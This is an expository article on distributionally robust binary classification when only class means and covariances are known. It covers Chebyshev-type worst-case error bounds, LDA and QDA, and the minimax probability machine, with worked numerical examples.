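# Distributionally robust binary classification from class means and covariances

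## Classifying when only means and covariances are known

Binary classification assigns an observation to one of two classes based on its measured features, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or default, or whether a tumour is benign or malignant. Most methods learn how to do this from many labelled cases. Distributionally robust classification uses only the mean of each class's features and a covariance matrix, which describes how those features vary together, to find a rule that is defensible for every population with those means and covariances. The subject belongs partly to statistics and partly to operations research.

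Cases where only the class means and covariances are known are fairly common. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit bureau that releases aggregate statistics but not individual records. A small hospital may have enough patients to estimate averages tolerably, but far too few to estimate the shape of a distribution in many dimensions.

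### The ideal rule

Let x be the vector of d features and let the label c be 0 or 1. The class proportion π_c is the share of the population that belongs to class c. The class-conditional distribution is the distribution of x among the members of class c, and f_c is its density where it has one. Prediction is then an inverse problem, in the phrase of *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024): the class comes first and produces the features, and one has to work back from the features to the class. Bayes' theorem does the reversal:

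P(c | x) = π_c f_c(x) / [π₀ f₀(x) + π₁ f₁(x)]

Labeling x as 1 is wrong with probability P(0 | x), and labeling it as 0 is wrong with probability P(1 | x). The probability of error is therefore smallest when the rule chooses the more probable class at every x. By Bayes' theorem, P(0 | x) and P(1 | x) have the same denominator, so this rule, called the Bayes rule, chooses the class c with the larger π_c f_c(x).

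The misclassification probability of any rule is π₀ times the share of class 0 that the rule labels 1, plus π₁ times the share of class 1 that it labels 0. The Bayes rule minimizes this probability. The minimum, called the Bayes error, is the average over x of the smaller of the two posterior probabilities. If the classes overlap, the Bayes error is positive, and no classifier can achieve a lower error.

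All of this presupposes f₀ and f₁, which a modeller with only summaries does not have.

### What the two summaries record

The mean vector μ_c lists the average of each feature in class c. The covariance matrix Σ_c has the variance of each feature on its diagonal. Its entry in row j and column k is the average product of the deviations of features j and k from their means, so it is positive when the two features tend to be high together. With d features, the mean and covariance contain d(d+3)/2 separate numbers per class, which is 5 for two features and 230 for twenty.

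If class c has mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, then for any weight vector a, the weighted sum aᵀx has mean aᵀμ_c and variance aᵀΣ_c a, whatever the distribution of x within the class. A linear classifier compares one such sum with a cut-off, so μ_c and Σ_c determine the mean and variance of that sum.

A class's mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c do not determine the shape of its distribution. With the same μ_c and Σ_c, a class may form two clumps with no members near the mean, have a long tail on one side, or have nine-tenths of its members packed at the centre and the rest far away. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) write in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that distributions with the same mean and covariance may have "dramatically different shapes and higher-order moments".

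A small example shows how much hangs on this. Let there be two features and equal class proportions, with

- class 0: mean (0, 0), covariance matrix I (both variances 1, no correlation);
- class 1: mean (6, 0), covariance matrix diag(4, 1) (variances 4 and 1, no correlation).

The second feature has the same mean and variance in both classes, so any separation must come from the first. The three populations below fit these numbers exactly.

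In one, both classes are Gaussian. The Bayes error is then about 2.1%.

In another, the first feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in class 0, and 4 or 8 with equal probability in class 1. The second feature is standard normal in both classes. The means and variances are as required, and the Bayes error is zero because the classes do not overlap.

In the third population, a fifth of class 0 is at (2, 0), and the rest is divided equally between (−0.5, 1.12) and (−0.5, −1.12). The first feature then has mean 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0 and variance 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, as required. A fifth of class 1 is also at (2, 0), and the rest is divided equally between (7, 1.12) and (7, −1.12). An observation at (2, 0) is equally likely to come from either class, so the Bayes error is 10%.

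So the same summaries are compatible with perfect classification and with an error nearly five times the Gaussian figure. The third population uses a construction from *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (Frigyik and Gupta, 2011), which places as much of both classes as the moments permit at one shared point. For a single feature with mean μ and variance σ², the largest share that can sit at a point Δ is σ²/(σ² + (Δ−μ)²). At Δ = 2 this is 1/5 for class 0 and 4/(4+16), again 1/5, for class 1. The construction gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because the classes might also overlap elsewhere. Frigyik and Gupta conclude that the Gaussian assumption gives fairly optimistic estimates of the Bayes error, and that the optimism grows with the difference between the two variances.

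The covariance does matter, though. Frigyik and Gupta show that when only the means are given, the Bayes error of two equally common classes can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, however far apart the means are. They spread both classes evenly over wider and wider intervals, each centred on its own class's mean, until the intervals overlap almost entirely.

### Distance in standard deviations

Given a mean and a covariance matrix, the natural way to ask how far a point lies from a class is the Mahalanobis distance, the square root of

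(x−μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (x−μ_c)

With one feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With several, the inverse covariance matrix adjusts for the class's spread in each direction and for correlation between features, so points at equal distance from the mean form an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions) instead of a circle. If a class with two features is Gaussian, 99% of its members lie within a distance of about 3.03.

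In the example, the point (2, 0) is 2 units from the mean of class 0 and 4 units from the mean of class 1, so it is much closer to class 0 in Euclidean distance. But class 1 has a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature, so those 4 units are only 2 standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/1 = 4 to class 0 and 4²/4 = 4 to class 1. Because these distances are equal, the point is useful for showing how the various rules differ.

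### Filling the gap with Gaussians

The classical response to the missing shape is to assume one. Suppose both class-conditional distributions are Gaussian, put the Gaussian density into π_c f_c(x), take logarithms and drop the constant. The Bayes rule then picks the class with the higher score

−½ ln det Σ_c − ½ (x−μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (x−μ_c) + ln π_c

This is quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), named for the quadratic curve that separates the two regions. The first term lowers the score of a class that is spread out, because a wider Gaussian has a lower peak density. The middle term raises the score when the Mahalanobis distance is small, and the last raises the score of the more common class.

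If one further assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the determinant and the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x are the same for both and drop out. What is left is linear in x:

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + ln π_c

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). In practice, the user replaces μ_c with the class's sample mean and π_c with its share of the training cases (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw 2024, *Robust discriminant analysis*). QDA uses each class's own sample covariance matrix, and LDA uses a pooled one that weights class c by n_c − 1, where n_c is its number of cases.

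With equal sample sizes, the pooled covariance matrix in the example is diag(2.5, 1). The table compares LDA and QDA with the rule that picks the class with the smaller Mahalanobis distance. In the table, x₁ is the first feature, and the error rates assume that both classes are Gaussian.

| Rule | Region labelled class 0 | Class 0 misclassified | Class 1 misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | x₁ < 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% |
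| QDA | −6.2 < x₁ < 2.2 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Smaller Mahalanobis distance | −6 < x₁ < 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

LDA assumes both classes have the same spread, so it puts the boundary halfway between the means and misclassifies more of class 1, which is wider. QDA puts this boundary much nearer to class 0. It also has a second boundary far to the left, on the opposite side of class 0 from class 1, beyond which it assigns points to class 1 because the wider Gaussian is denser at that distance. At (2, 0), where the Mahalanobis distances to the two classes are equal, the QDA scores are −2 for class 0 and −2.69 for class 1 (leaving out ln π_c, which is equal for both). The determinant term accounts for the whole difference and makes class 0 twice as probable as class 1 at this point.

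If the classes are Gaussian, QDA is the Bayes rule, so no classifier has a lower error rate. The same is true of LDA if the classes also have equal covariances. Otherwise, the Gaussian formula can understate the error rate. In the third population above, QDA does as well as any rule could, but the formula gives an error of 2.1% when the actual error is 10%. QDA can also choose a poor boundary. Suppose class 0 is at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 as before, and class 1 has 21.7% of its members at x₁ = 2.2 and the others at about 7.05. The means and variances are again the prescribed ones, but QDA misclassifies every class 1 member at 2.2, for an overall error of almost 11%, while a cut at 1.5 would make no errors.

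The means and covariances usually have to be estimated, and mislabeled cases or outliers can distort them. Hubert and colleagues drew 80 and 100 cases from two Gaussian classes with two features, and QDA misclassified three of them. They then swapped the labels of four cases in each class and replaced thirteen others with outliers. The fitted ellipses grew and the boundary shifted substantially. Their remedy is to estimate each mean and covariance from the most tightly concentrated part of the class. This is robustness in the older statistical sense of protection against bad data points, and QDA still assumes that each class is Gaussian. Each class also needs at least d+1 cases, because with fewer its sample covariance matrix has no inverse and the quadratic score is undefined.

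### Ambiguity sets

Instead of assuming that a class's distribution has a particular shape, the modeller can allow every shape. An ambiguity set is the set of distributions that the modeller regards as possible for a class. If only the mean and covariance matrix are fixed, it is the Chebyshev set, which contains every distribution with that mean and covariance, whether smooth or concentrated on a few points. The name recalls Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie more than k standard deviations from its mean. If the mean and covariance are themselves uncertain, the modeller can take the union of the Chebyshev sets for every pair that seems credible.

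There are two ways to treat such a set, and the more familiar is to guard against its worst member. The modeller chooses the decision boundary that minimises the worst-case error, which occurs when each class has whichever distribution in its set puts the most probability on the wrong side of the boundary. This gives a ceiling on the error rate that holds for every distribution in the set. Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same approach to decisions generally, minimising the expected loss under the least favourable distribution. Kuhn and colleagues connect it with ambiguity aversion, the tendency of people to prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Their example is Ellsberg's thought experiment, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose mixture they don't know.

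The worst-case distribution may be unrealistic, since hardly any real class has exactly a fifth of its members at one point and the rest at two others. Kuhn and colleagues grant that sets built from moments always contain implausible distributions, which ample data would rule out. This is a strong objection when the modeller has thousands of cases per class and has discarded everything except the means and covariances. It is much weaker when only the means and covariances are available.

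The other attitude is optimistic and starts from the observation x. For each class, one finds the distribution in its ambiguity set that best explains x, meaning the one that gives x the highest probability or likelihood. One then chooses the class whose best explanation gives the higher value. For the point (2, 0), the three-point distributions of the third population are best explanations, because each gives the point a probability of 1/5 and no distribution with the same mean and covariance gives it more. A distribution that seems contrived as a worst case can therefore still be the best explanation of an observation.

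The Gaussian approach came first. Fisher introduced the linear discriminant in 1936, and Anderson and Bahadur worked out linear rules for Gaussian classes with unequal covariances in 1962. In 1958, Herbert Scarf solved a stocking problem for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, which is usually counted as the first work in distributionally robust optimisation. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Minimax Probability Machine* (2001). They observed that doubts about distributional assumptions had led many to give up class-conditional densities, and proposed to keep the densities but guard against all those with the given moments. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues gave a fuller treatment in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002), including the case where the moments are themselves in error. The optimistic rule came much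 later, in *Robust Bayesian Classification Using an Optimistic Score Ratio* (Nguyen, Si and Blanchet, 2020). It compares how well each class can explain the point at best, allowing the means and covariances to move within a chosen radius of their estimates. At radius zero and with a threshold of 1, scoring by the probability of the point reduces to comparing Mahalanobis distances, and scoring by Gaussian likelihood reduces to QDA with equal class proportions. At (2, 0), the first gives a tie and the second favours class 0.

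## The worst error that a mean and a covariance allow

Take a class with mean μ and covariance Σ, and a linear rule that misclassifies those of its members with aᵀx ≥ b. Those points fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The distance from the class mean to the boundary, in standard deviations of the weighted sum, is

κ = (b − aᵀμ) / √(aᵀΣa)

If κ is positive, the class mean is on the correct side, and the largest share of the class that any distribution in the Chebyshev set can place in the half-space is 1/(1+κ²). A boundary two standard deviations from the mean can therefore misclassify up to 20% of the class, compared with 2.3% if the class is Gaussian.

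Bienaymé in 1853 and Chebyshev in 1867 bounded the two tails together by 1/κ². Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, credit the one-sided form to Cantelli in 1928. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, found it as an exercise in Uspensky's 1937 textbook and were puzzled that later textbooks left it out.

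### A quadratic above a step

Let z = (aᵀx − aᵀμ)/√(aᵀΣa), which has mean 0 and variance 1. The probability of an error is the mean of a step function that equals 1 when z ≥ κ and 0 otherwise, and it depends on the shape of the distribution. But the quadratic αz² + βz + γ has mean α + γ under every distribution in the Chebyshev set. So if the quadratic is nowhere below the step function, α + γ is an upper bound on the probability of an error for every distribution in the set.

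Consider the quadratics ((z+c)/(κ+c))² with c ≥ 0. They are never negative, they equal 1 at z = κ, and they rise from there, so each of them stays above the step. The mean is (1+c²)/(κ+c)². With κ = 2, the choice c = 0 gives 0.25, which is Chebyshev's 1/κ². The choice c = 1 gives 0.222, and c = 1/2 gives 0.2. Setting the derivative to zero shows that c = 1/κ is the best choice for every κ, and then

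P(z ≥ κ) ≤ E[((1+κz)/(1+κ²))²] = (1+κ²)/(1+κ²)² = 1/(1+κ²)

The same method works with several variables and other sets of errors. It minimizes the mean over non-negative quadratics that are at least 1 on the set. Marshall and Olkin (1960) did this in *A One-Sided Inequality of the Chebyshev Type* for the event that at least one of several variables is large.

### The distribution that attains the bound

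The inequality is an equality only if the quadratic and the step agree wherever the distribution has mass. They agree only at z = −1/κ, where both are 0, and at z = κ, where both are 1. If the mass at κ is p, a mean of zero requires pκ = (1−p)/κ, so p = 1/(1+κ²), and the variance is then 1. With κ = 2, the distribution has mass 0.2 at +2 and 0.8 at −0.5. Its mean is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and its variance is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

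No other distribution attains the bound, so no distribution is the worst case for two different cut-offs. If the boundary moves from 2 to 2.1 standard deviations, the distribution above produces no errors, and a slightly different one becomes the worst case.

It remains to build a class with d features whose weighted sum behaves like this. Let

x = μ + z Σa/√(aᵀΣa) + w

where w is independent of z and has mean zero and covariance Σ − Σaaᵀ Σ/(aᵀΣa). Then x has mean μ and covariance Σ. The variance of aᵀw is zero, so w does not affect the sum. The number of features therefore makes no difference to the bound.

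In the example with class 0 at (0, 0) and class 1 at (6, 0), a boundary at x₁ = 2 is two standard deviations from both means, so the worst-case error is 20% for each class. If a fifth of each class sits at (2, 0), every rule has an error of at least 10%. A rule with its boundary fixed at x₁ = 2 can have an error of 20%, because class 0's fifth may sit just to the right of the boundary and class 1's just to the left. LDA's boundary, x₁ = 3, is 3 standard deviations from class 0 and 1.5 from class 1. Its worst-case errors are 10% and 31%, compared with 0.1% and 6.7% in the Gaussian calculation.

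The rule that picks the class with the smaller Mahalanobis distance has a second boundary at x₁ = −6, beyond which it also misclassifies class 0. This second boundary does not increase the worst-case error. Ion and colleagues show that the bound on the total probability of both tails is still 1/(1+κ²) if the nearer boundary is κ standard deviations away and the farther one is at least κ + 2/κ (3 here).

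Knowing the moments of each class separately matters. *Tight Bounds for the Expected Risk of Linear Classifiers* (Honorio and Jaakkola, 2014) bounds the error of a fixed linear rule from the mean and covariance of the features after multiplying them by the class label, +1 or −1, which merges the two classes into one population. For the boundary at x₁ = 2 and equal class proportions, the signed distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side, has mean 3 and variance 3.5 in the merged population. The resulting bound is 3.5/12.5 = 28%, compared with 20% from the separate moments.

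### Convex sets and single points

A half-space is one kind of convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For any convex set S, let D be the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the class mean to a point of S. The largest probability of S under a given mean and covariance is

1/(1+D²)

This follows from the one-sided bound. Let x* be the point of S closest to the mean, and consider the weighted sum aᵀx with a = Σ⁻¹v, where v = x* − μ. This sum has standard deviation √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) = D, and at x* it exceeds its mean by D². No point of S can have a smaller sum than x*, because a short step from x* towards such a point would stay inside S and come closer to the mean. So S lies within a half-space whose boundary is D²/D = D standard deviations from the mean.

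A distribution attains the bound by putting mass 1/(1+D²) at x*. To match the class mean and covariance, the rest must have mean μ − v/D² and covariance (1 + 1/D²)(Σ − vvᵀ/D²), which is a valid covariance matrix because vᵀΣ⁻¹v = D². For class 0 and the point (2, 0), the rest must have mean (−0.5, 0), variance 0 in the first feature and variance 1.25 in the second. The other two points of the earlier three-point example meet these requirements. Bertsimas and Popescu show that d + 1 points are always enough. If S does not include its boundary, or if it contains the mean, some distributions come arbitrarily close to the bound but may not reach it.

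A single point x is also a convex set, and D is then its Mahalanobis distance from μ. A distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ can give x a probability of at most 1/(1 + (x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)), the upper bound that optimistic scoring later uses. A half-space two standard deviations from the mean and the nearest point on its boundary have the same upper bound, 0.2.

Marshall and Olkin derived sharp bounds of this type for random vectors in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequalities* (1960), and Bertsimas and Popescu credit them with an equivalent form of the formula for convex sets. In 1963 Isii proved the general duality behind it for random vectors: the highest probability over distributions equals the lowest mean of any quadratic that stays above the step. Bertsimas and Popescu later gave a new proof and the version with D.

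Marshall and Olkin (1961), in *Game Theoretic Proof That Chebyshev Inequalities Are Sharp*, reach the same equality through a game, without needing the set to be convex. One player picks a non-negative quadratic whose mean under the given moments is at most 1. The other picks a distribution that lies entirely in the set of errors. The first player wants the mean of the quadratic under that distribution to be as large as possible, and the second wants it to be as small as possible. With κ = 2, the first player's best choice is (1+2z)²/5, which has mean 1 and is at least 5 wherever z ≥ 2. The second player's best reply is to put all the probability at z = 2. The value of the game is 5, and the bound is its reciprocal, 1/5. The second player's choice also gives the part of the extremal distribution that lies in the set of errors, and the leftover moments determine the rest.

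The formula with D can fail when the set is not convex. The set where z is at least 2 or at most −2 is also at distance 2 from the mean, but its largest probability is 1/4, reached by putting probability 1/8 at each of ±2 and 3/4 at 0. The best quadratic still gives the exact bound, and Bertsimas and Popescu show how to find it in polynomial time when the set is a union of a modest number of disjoint convex pieces.

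They also show that computing the best bound from means and covariances becomes NP-hard if the features cannot be negative, as with incomes or tumour sizes, or if third moments are also known. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist in either case. With one feature, both cases are tractable. A single non-negative feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ obeys the same bound 1/(1+κ²) as long as the lower of the two points, μ − σ/κ, is not negative.

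### What assumptions about shape buy

The worst-case distribution is asymmetric and concentrated on two points, so an assumption that excludes either property lowers the bound. The table gives the largest tail probability of the weighted sum at κ = 2 under several assumptions, and the κ at which each bound falls to 1%.

| Assumption | Bound on P(z ≥ κ) | At κ = 2 | κ for 1% | Distribution that attains it at κ = 2 |
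|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/(1+κ²) | 0.200 | 9.95 | 0.2 at 2, 0.8 at −0.5 |
| Sub-Gaussian | exp(−κ²/2) | 0.135 | 3.03 | None |
| Symmetric | 1/(2κ²) | 0.125 | 7.07 | 1/8 at each of ±2, 3/4 at 0 |
| Unimodal | 4/(9(1+κ²)) | 0.089 | 6.59 | 11/15 at −0.5, 4/15 evenly from −0.5 to 3.25 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | 2/(9κ²) | 0.056 | 4.71 | 2/3 at 0, 1/3 evenly from −3 to 3 |
| Gaussian | 1 − Φ(κ) | 0.023 | 2.33 | The Gaussian itself |

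Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A unimodal distribution has a single peak and falls away on both sides, possibly with a point mass at the peak. The formulas for the symmetric and unimodal families hold only when κ is at least about 1.3, and other formulas apply below that. Ion and colleagues prove that these bounds are sharp. *Optimally Training a Cascade Classifier* (Shen, Wang and van den Hengel, 2010) lists matching conditions for a half-space in any number of dimensions, covering the arbitrary, symmetric, symmetric unimodal and Gaussian families.

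Symmetry lowers the bound because any mass at +2 must be matched by equal mass at −2, which uses up variance. Unimodality rules out a separate clump beyond the boundary and contributes the factor 4/9, which goes back to an inequality that Gauss proved in 1823. Requiring the peak of a unimodal distribution to be at its mean as well lowers the bound at κ = 2 only from 0.089 to 0.085.

The proof for the sub-Gaussian row replaces the quadratic with an exponential. Here, a standardised variable is sub-Gaussian if the mean of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²/2), its value for a Gaussian, for every λ. The function exp(κ(z−κ)) lies above the step, and taking λ = κ shows that its mean is at most exp(κ²/2 − κ²) = exp(−κ²/2). Honorio and Jaakkola claim that this bound is tight and offer a three-point distribution that attains it. They argue that the distribution is sub-Gaussian because it is bounded, but boundedness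 does not ensure that the inequality holds with the variable's own variance, as their definition requires.

Pinelis (2021), in *Exact converses to a reverse AM–GM inequality*, proves a strictly smaller bound for every κ > 0. The exponential equals the step function only at z = κ, and a variable with mean zero cannot have all its mass there. One of Pinelis's formulas, (exp(κ²/2) − 1)/(exp(κ²) − 1 − κ²), gives 0.129 at κ = 2. So 0.135 is a valid upper bound for sub-Gaussian classes, but no such class reaches it.

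At κ = 2 symmetry alone gives a slightly lower bound than sub-Gaussian tails do, but at κ = 3 the bounds are 5.6% for symmetric classes and 1.1% for sub-Gaussian ones. The order reverses because bounds that rest on variance alone, with or without symmetry or a single peak, shrink only like 1/κ². Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% with no assumption about shape requires the class mean to be almost ten standard deviations from the boundary. To guarantee that at least a share p of the class is on the correct side, κ must be at least √(p/(1−p)). Madani, Lisser and Toffano (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization*, use the same factor in constraints that must hold with a prescribed probability, and test their models on a problem of directing signals from an antenna array.

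### Is the worst case realistic?

The two-point distribution is as artificial as the earlier three-point one, and no real class would be arranged around a boundary that the modeller has not yet drawn. But the size of the bound does not depend on these unrealistic features. It does not require extreme outliers either, because the whole distribution lies between 0.5 standard deviations below the mean and 2 above it.

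Suppose instead that a class consists of two Gaussian subgroups, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The smaller, 14% of the class, has mean 2.36, and the larger has mean −0.38. The whole class has mean 0 and variance 1. About 12.4% of it lies beyond 2, which is more than five times the Gaussian figure and over three-fifths of the bound. A disease with a less common variant could look like this, as could loan applicants among whom a minority have an unusual source of income. The main danger is therefore a subgroup that cannot be detected from the mean and covariance, and the two-point distribution is an idealised version of this case.

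But sums of many features often look roughly Gaussian. Shen and colleagues call the general bound too conservative for many problems, and cite earlier evidence that a Gaussian approximates the classifier outputs used in face detection well. The usual reason to expect this is the central limit theorem, which requires more than a covariance matrix can establish. Many features can shift together in a subgroup even when their covariances are zero, and Bertsimas and Popescu show that the sum of uncorrelated but dependent features can still have a tail probability of 1/(1+κ²), no matter how many features there are.

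Lanckriet and colleagues trained worst-case linear rules on five data sets and compared the guaranteed ceiling on the error with the actual error on held-out cases. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data the ceiling was 15.6% and the actual error was 2.8%. Their rule gives both classes the same κ, so a ceiling of 15.6% means that κ was about 2.3, and Gaussian classes would then have had an error of about 1%. On the sonar data the ceiling was 37.6%, the Gaussian figure was about 10%, and the actual error was 24.9%. In all five cases the actual error fell between the Gaussian figure and the ceiling, and in four it was much nearer to the Gaussian figure. The sonar data have 60 features and only about 200 cases, so errors in the estimated covariances probably explain part of the excess over the Gaussian figure there.

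This suggests that the bound is a poor forecast of the error, though five data sets are too few to show how often a class comes close to it. A modeller with good reason to believe that each class has a single peak can use the lower figures in the table. Ion and colleagues regard unimodality as a natural assumption in industrial process control, where one stable process produces all the measurements. For patients or loan applicants, it amounts to a claim that there is no hidden subgroup, and this cannot be confirmed from means and covariances. A small sample may not help much either. If a subgroup makes up 14% of a class, ten cases drawn at random have a 22% chance of including none of its members.

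## The minimax probability machine

For a fixed linear boundary, the worst-case error of each class depends only on κ, the number of standard deviations between the class mean and the boundary. The minimax probability machine (MPM) of Lanckriet and colleagues chooses the boundary that maximizes the smaller of the two classes' κ values, which minimizes the larger worst-case error.

### From two guarantees to one ratio

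The minimax probability machine labels x as class 1 if aᵀx ≥ b and as class 0 otherwise. The standard deviations of aᵀx in classes 0 and 1 are s₀ = √(aᵀΣ₀a) and s₁ = √(aᵀΣ₁a). The method chooses a and b to maximize α, where at least a share α of each class must be labeled correctly under every distribution in that class's Chebyshev set.

Each of these two requirements covers infinitely many distributions, but the one-sided bound turns it into a single inequality. A worst-case error of 1/(1+κ²) is at most 1−α exactly when κ is at least √(α/(1−α)). This quantity rises steadily with α, so maximising α is the same as maximising the κ that both classes can reach:

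b − aᵀμ₀ ≥ κ s₀

aᵀμ₁ − b ≥ κ s₁

Adding the two lines removes b and leaves aᵀ(μ₁−μ₀) ≥ κ(s₀+s₁). If this holds, there is always a suitable b, because any value from aᵀμ₀ + κs₀ to aᵀμ₁ − κs₁ will do. For a given direction a, the best achievable κ is therefore

aᵀ(μ₁−μ₀) / (s₀ + s₁)

which is the gap between the two projected means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. Doubling a doubles the top and the bottom, so only its direction matters and its length can be fixed by setting the top equal to 1. What remains is

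minimise √(aᵀΣ₀a) + √(aᵀΣ₁a) subject to aᵀ(μ₁−μ₀) = 1

Let a* be the solution, with s₀ and s₁ now the standard deviations along a*. Then

- κ* = 1/(s₀ + s₁),
- b* = a*ᵀμ₀ + κ*s₀ = a*ᵀμ₁ − κ*s₁,
- α* = κ*²/(1+κ*²).

The two expressions for b* agree because the interval of suitable cut-offs shrinks to a single point at the optimum. Both classes then have the same κ and the same guarantee, regardless of their proportions or how serious each kind of error is. If the two means coincide, no vector a satisfies the constraint, and no linear rule has a κ above zero for both classes.

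In the running example the means are (0, 0) and (6, 0), so the constraint 6a₁ = 1 gives a₁ = 1/6. The sum to minimise, √(1/36 + a₂²) + √(4/36 + a₂²), is smallest at a₂ = 0, where it equals 1/6 + 2/6 = 1/2. So κ* = 2, b* = 0 + 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and the boundary x₁/6 = 1/3 is the line x₁ = 2. At least 80% of each class is on the correct side of this line. For the linear discriminant analysis boundary, x₁ = 3, the corresponding bounds are 90% for the class with mean (0, 0) and 69% for the other class.

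The minimisation is a second-order cone program. The standard deviation √(aᵀΣa) is the length of the vector Σ^½a, where Σ^½ is the symmetric square root of Σ, and this length is a convex function of a. The standard form introduces two variables t₀ and t₁ and minimises t₀ + t₁, with the further constraint that Σ_c^½a has length at most t_c for each class c. These constraints place each pair (t_c, Σ_c^½a) in a second-order cone, the set of pairs of a number t and a vector no longer than t. Because the problem is convex, any local minimum is global. If both covariance matrices are invertible, the minimiser is unique.

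### Two ellipsoids that grow until they touch

Let E_c(κ) be the ellipsoid of points within Mahalanobis distance κ of the mean of class c. The largest value of aᵀx over E₀(κ) is aᵀμ₀ + κs₀, and the smallest over E₁(κ) is aᵀμ₁ − κs₁. These are the endpoints of the interval for b, so the inequalities require the boundary to separate E₀(κ) from E₁(κ).

When κ is small, the ellipsoids are far apart and many boundaries separate them. As κ grows, the gap narrows, and at κ* the ellipsoids touch at one point. Only their common tangent plane still separates them, and that plane is the MPM boundary. The touching point minimizes the larger of the two Mahalanobis distances to the class means, and the minimum is κ*.

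In the example, E₀(κ) is a circle of radius κ around the origin. E₁(κ) is an ellipse around (6, 0) that extends 2κ along the first feature and κ along the second. They touch when κ + 2κ = 6, which gives κ* = 2 again. The touching point is (2, 0), where the two Mahalanobis distances are equal.

El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, interprets the same picture without probabilities. If the members of each class may be anywhere in its ellipsoid, the MPM boundary is the one that separates the classes for the largest possible ellipsoids.

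### Solving the program

The constraint can be built into the variables. Any a that satisfies it equals a fixed vector along μ₁−μ₀ plus some combination of the d−1 directions perpendicular to μ₁−μ₀, so the problem becomes an unconstrained one in d−1 variables. A general-purpose interior-point solver can handle it. Lanckriet and colleagues instead used an iterative method that needs nothing beyond least squares. It rests on the identity

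s = the minimum over t > 0 of ½(t + s²/t)

where the minimum is at t = s. Replacing both standard deviations in this way turns the objective into a function of a, t₀ and t₁, which the method minimises in alternation. With a fixed, the best t₀ and t₁ are the current standard deviations. With t₀ and t₁ fixed, the objective is quadratic in a, and the solution is proportional to

(Σ₀/t₀ + Σ₁/t₁)⁻¹ (μ₁−μ₀)

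Neither step can increase the objective, and because the problem is convex the iterations approach the global minimum.

The running example is too simple to show this, because every step gives the direction of the first feature. Suppose instead that the mean of class 1 is (6, 3), with the same covariances. Starting from t₀ = t₁, the first step gives a₂/a₁ = 1.25. The standard deviation of the weighted sum is then 1.47 times as large in class 1 as in class 0, so the next step gives Σ₁ less weight and the ratio falls to 1.106. It falls to 1.092 and then 1.091 in the following steps, and settles there. κ rises from 2.463 after the first step to 2.467 after the second, and then changes only in the fifth significant figure.

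Each step of the solver involves a linear system in about d unknowns, which takes on the order of d³ operations to solve. An interior-point solver takes the same order of operations in the worst case. Estimating the means and covariances from n cases adds only about nd² operations, so the total of nd³ given by Lanckriet and colleagues is higher than necessary. For 60 features and 187 cases, forming the covariances takes about 670,000 operations, and each step of the solver takes 216,000 times a modest constant. If the modeller already has the means and covariances, the computation does not depend on the number of cases.

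### One boundary for many assumptions about shape

Suppose now that both classes are Gaussian. A class whose mean is κ standard deviations from the boundary then has accuracy Φ(κ), so an accuracy of α requires κ ≥ Φ⁻¹(α) instead of κ ≥ √(α/(1−α)). The two inequalities for b are otherwise the same. Both lower bounds on κ increase with α, so maximising α still means maximising κ, and a*, b* and κ* do not change. Only the accuracy computed from κ* differs. For the boundary x₁ = 2, it is 97.7% per class instead of 80%.

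The argument works for any family of distributions in which the required κ increases with α. *Training Effective Node Classifiers for Cascade Classification* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gives κ as a function of α for symmetric classes and for symmetric classes with a single peak. Either assumption raises the guarantee for x₁ = 2 above 80% without moving the boundary.

The earlier construction turns a worst case for the weighted sum into a class with d features, but it does not by itself ensure that the whole class is symmetric or single-peaked. In *A General Projection Property for Distribution Families*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2009) prove that a suitable class exists under either restriction, and also under log-concavity (the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian).

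For symmetric classes, however, the worst-case error stays at 50% for every κ between 0 and 1, because half of the class may be one standard deviation above the mean and half one below. If κ* is less than 1, the MPM boundary is still optimal for symmetric classes, but so is any other boundary between the two means, all with a worst-case error of 50%.

The result also depends on requiring the same accuracy for both classes and maximising it. Under a different objective, the boundary can depend on the assumed shape, as in the margin-based variant below.

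### Fisher's discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant also uses only the means and covariances. Kim, Magnani and Boyd, in *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, set the two criteria side by side. Fisher's rule maximises the gap between the projected means divided by √(s₀² + s₁²), and the MPM maximises the same gap divided by s₀ + s₁. Fisher's direction has a closed form,

(Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹ (μ₁−μ₀)

which is what the iterative solver computes in its first step when it starts from t₀ = t₁. The MPM solution is thus a Fisher discriminant in which each covariance matrix is divided by that class's own standard deviation along the solution. If one covariance matrix is a multiple of the other, the two directions coincide. They also coincide in the running example, because the means differ only along an axis that the two ellipses share.

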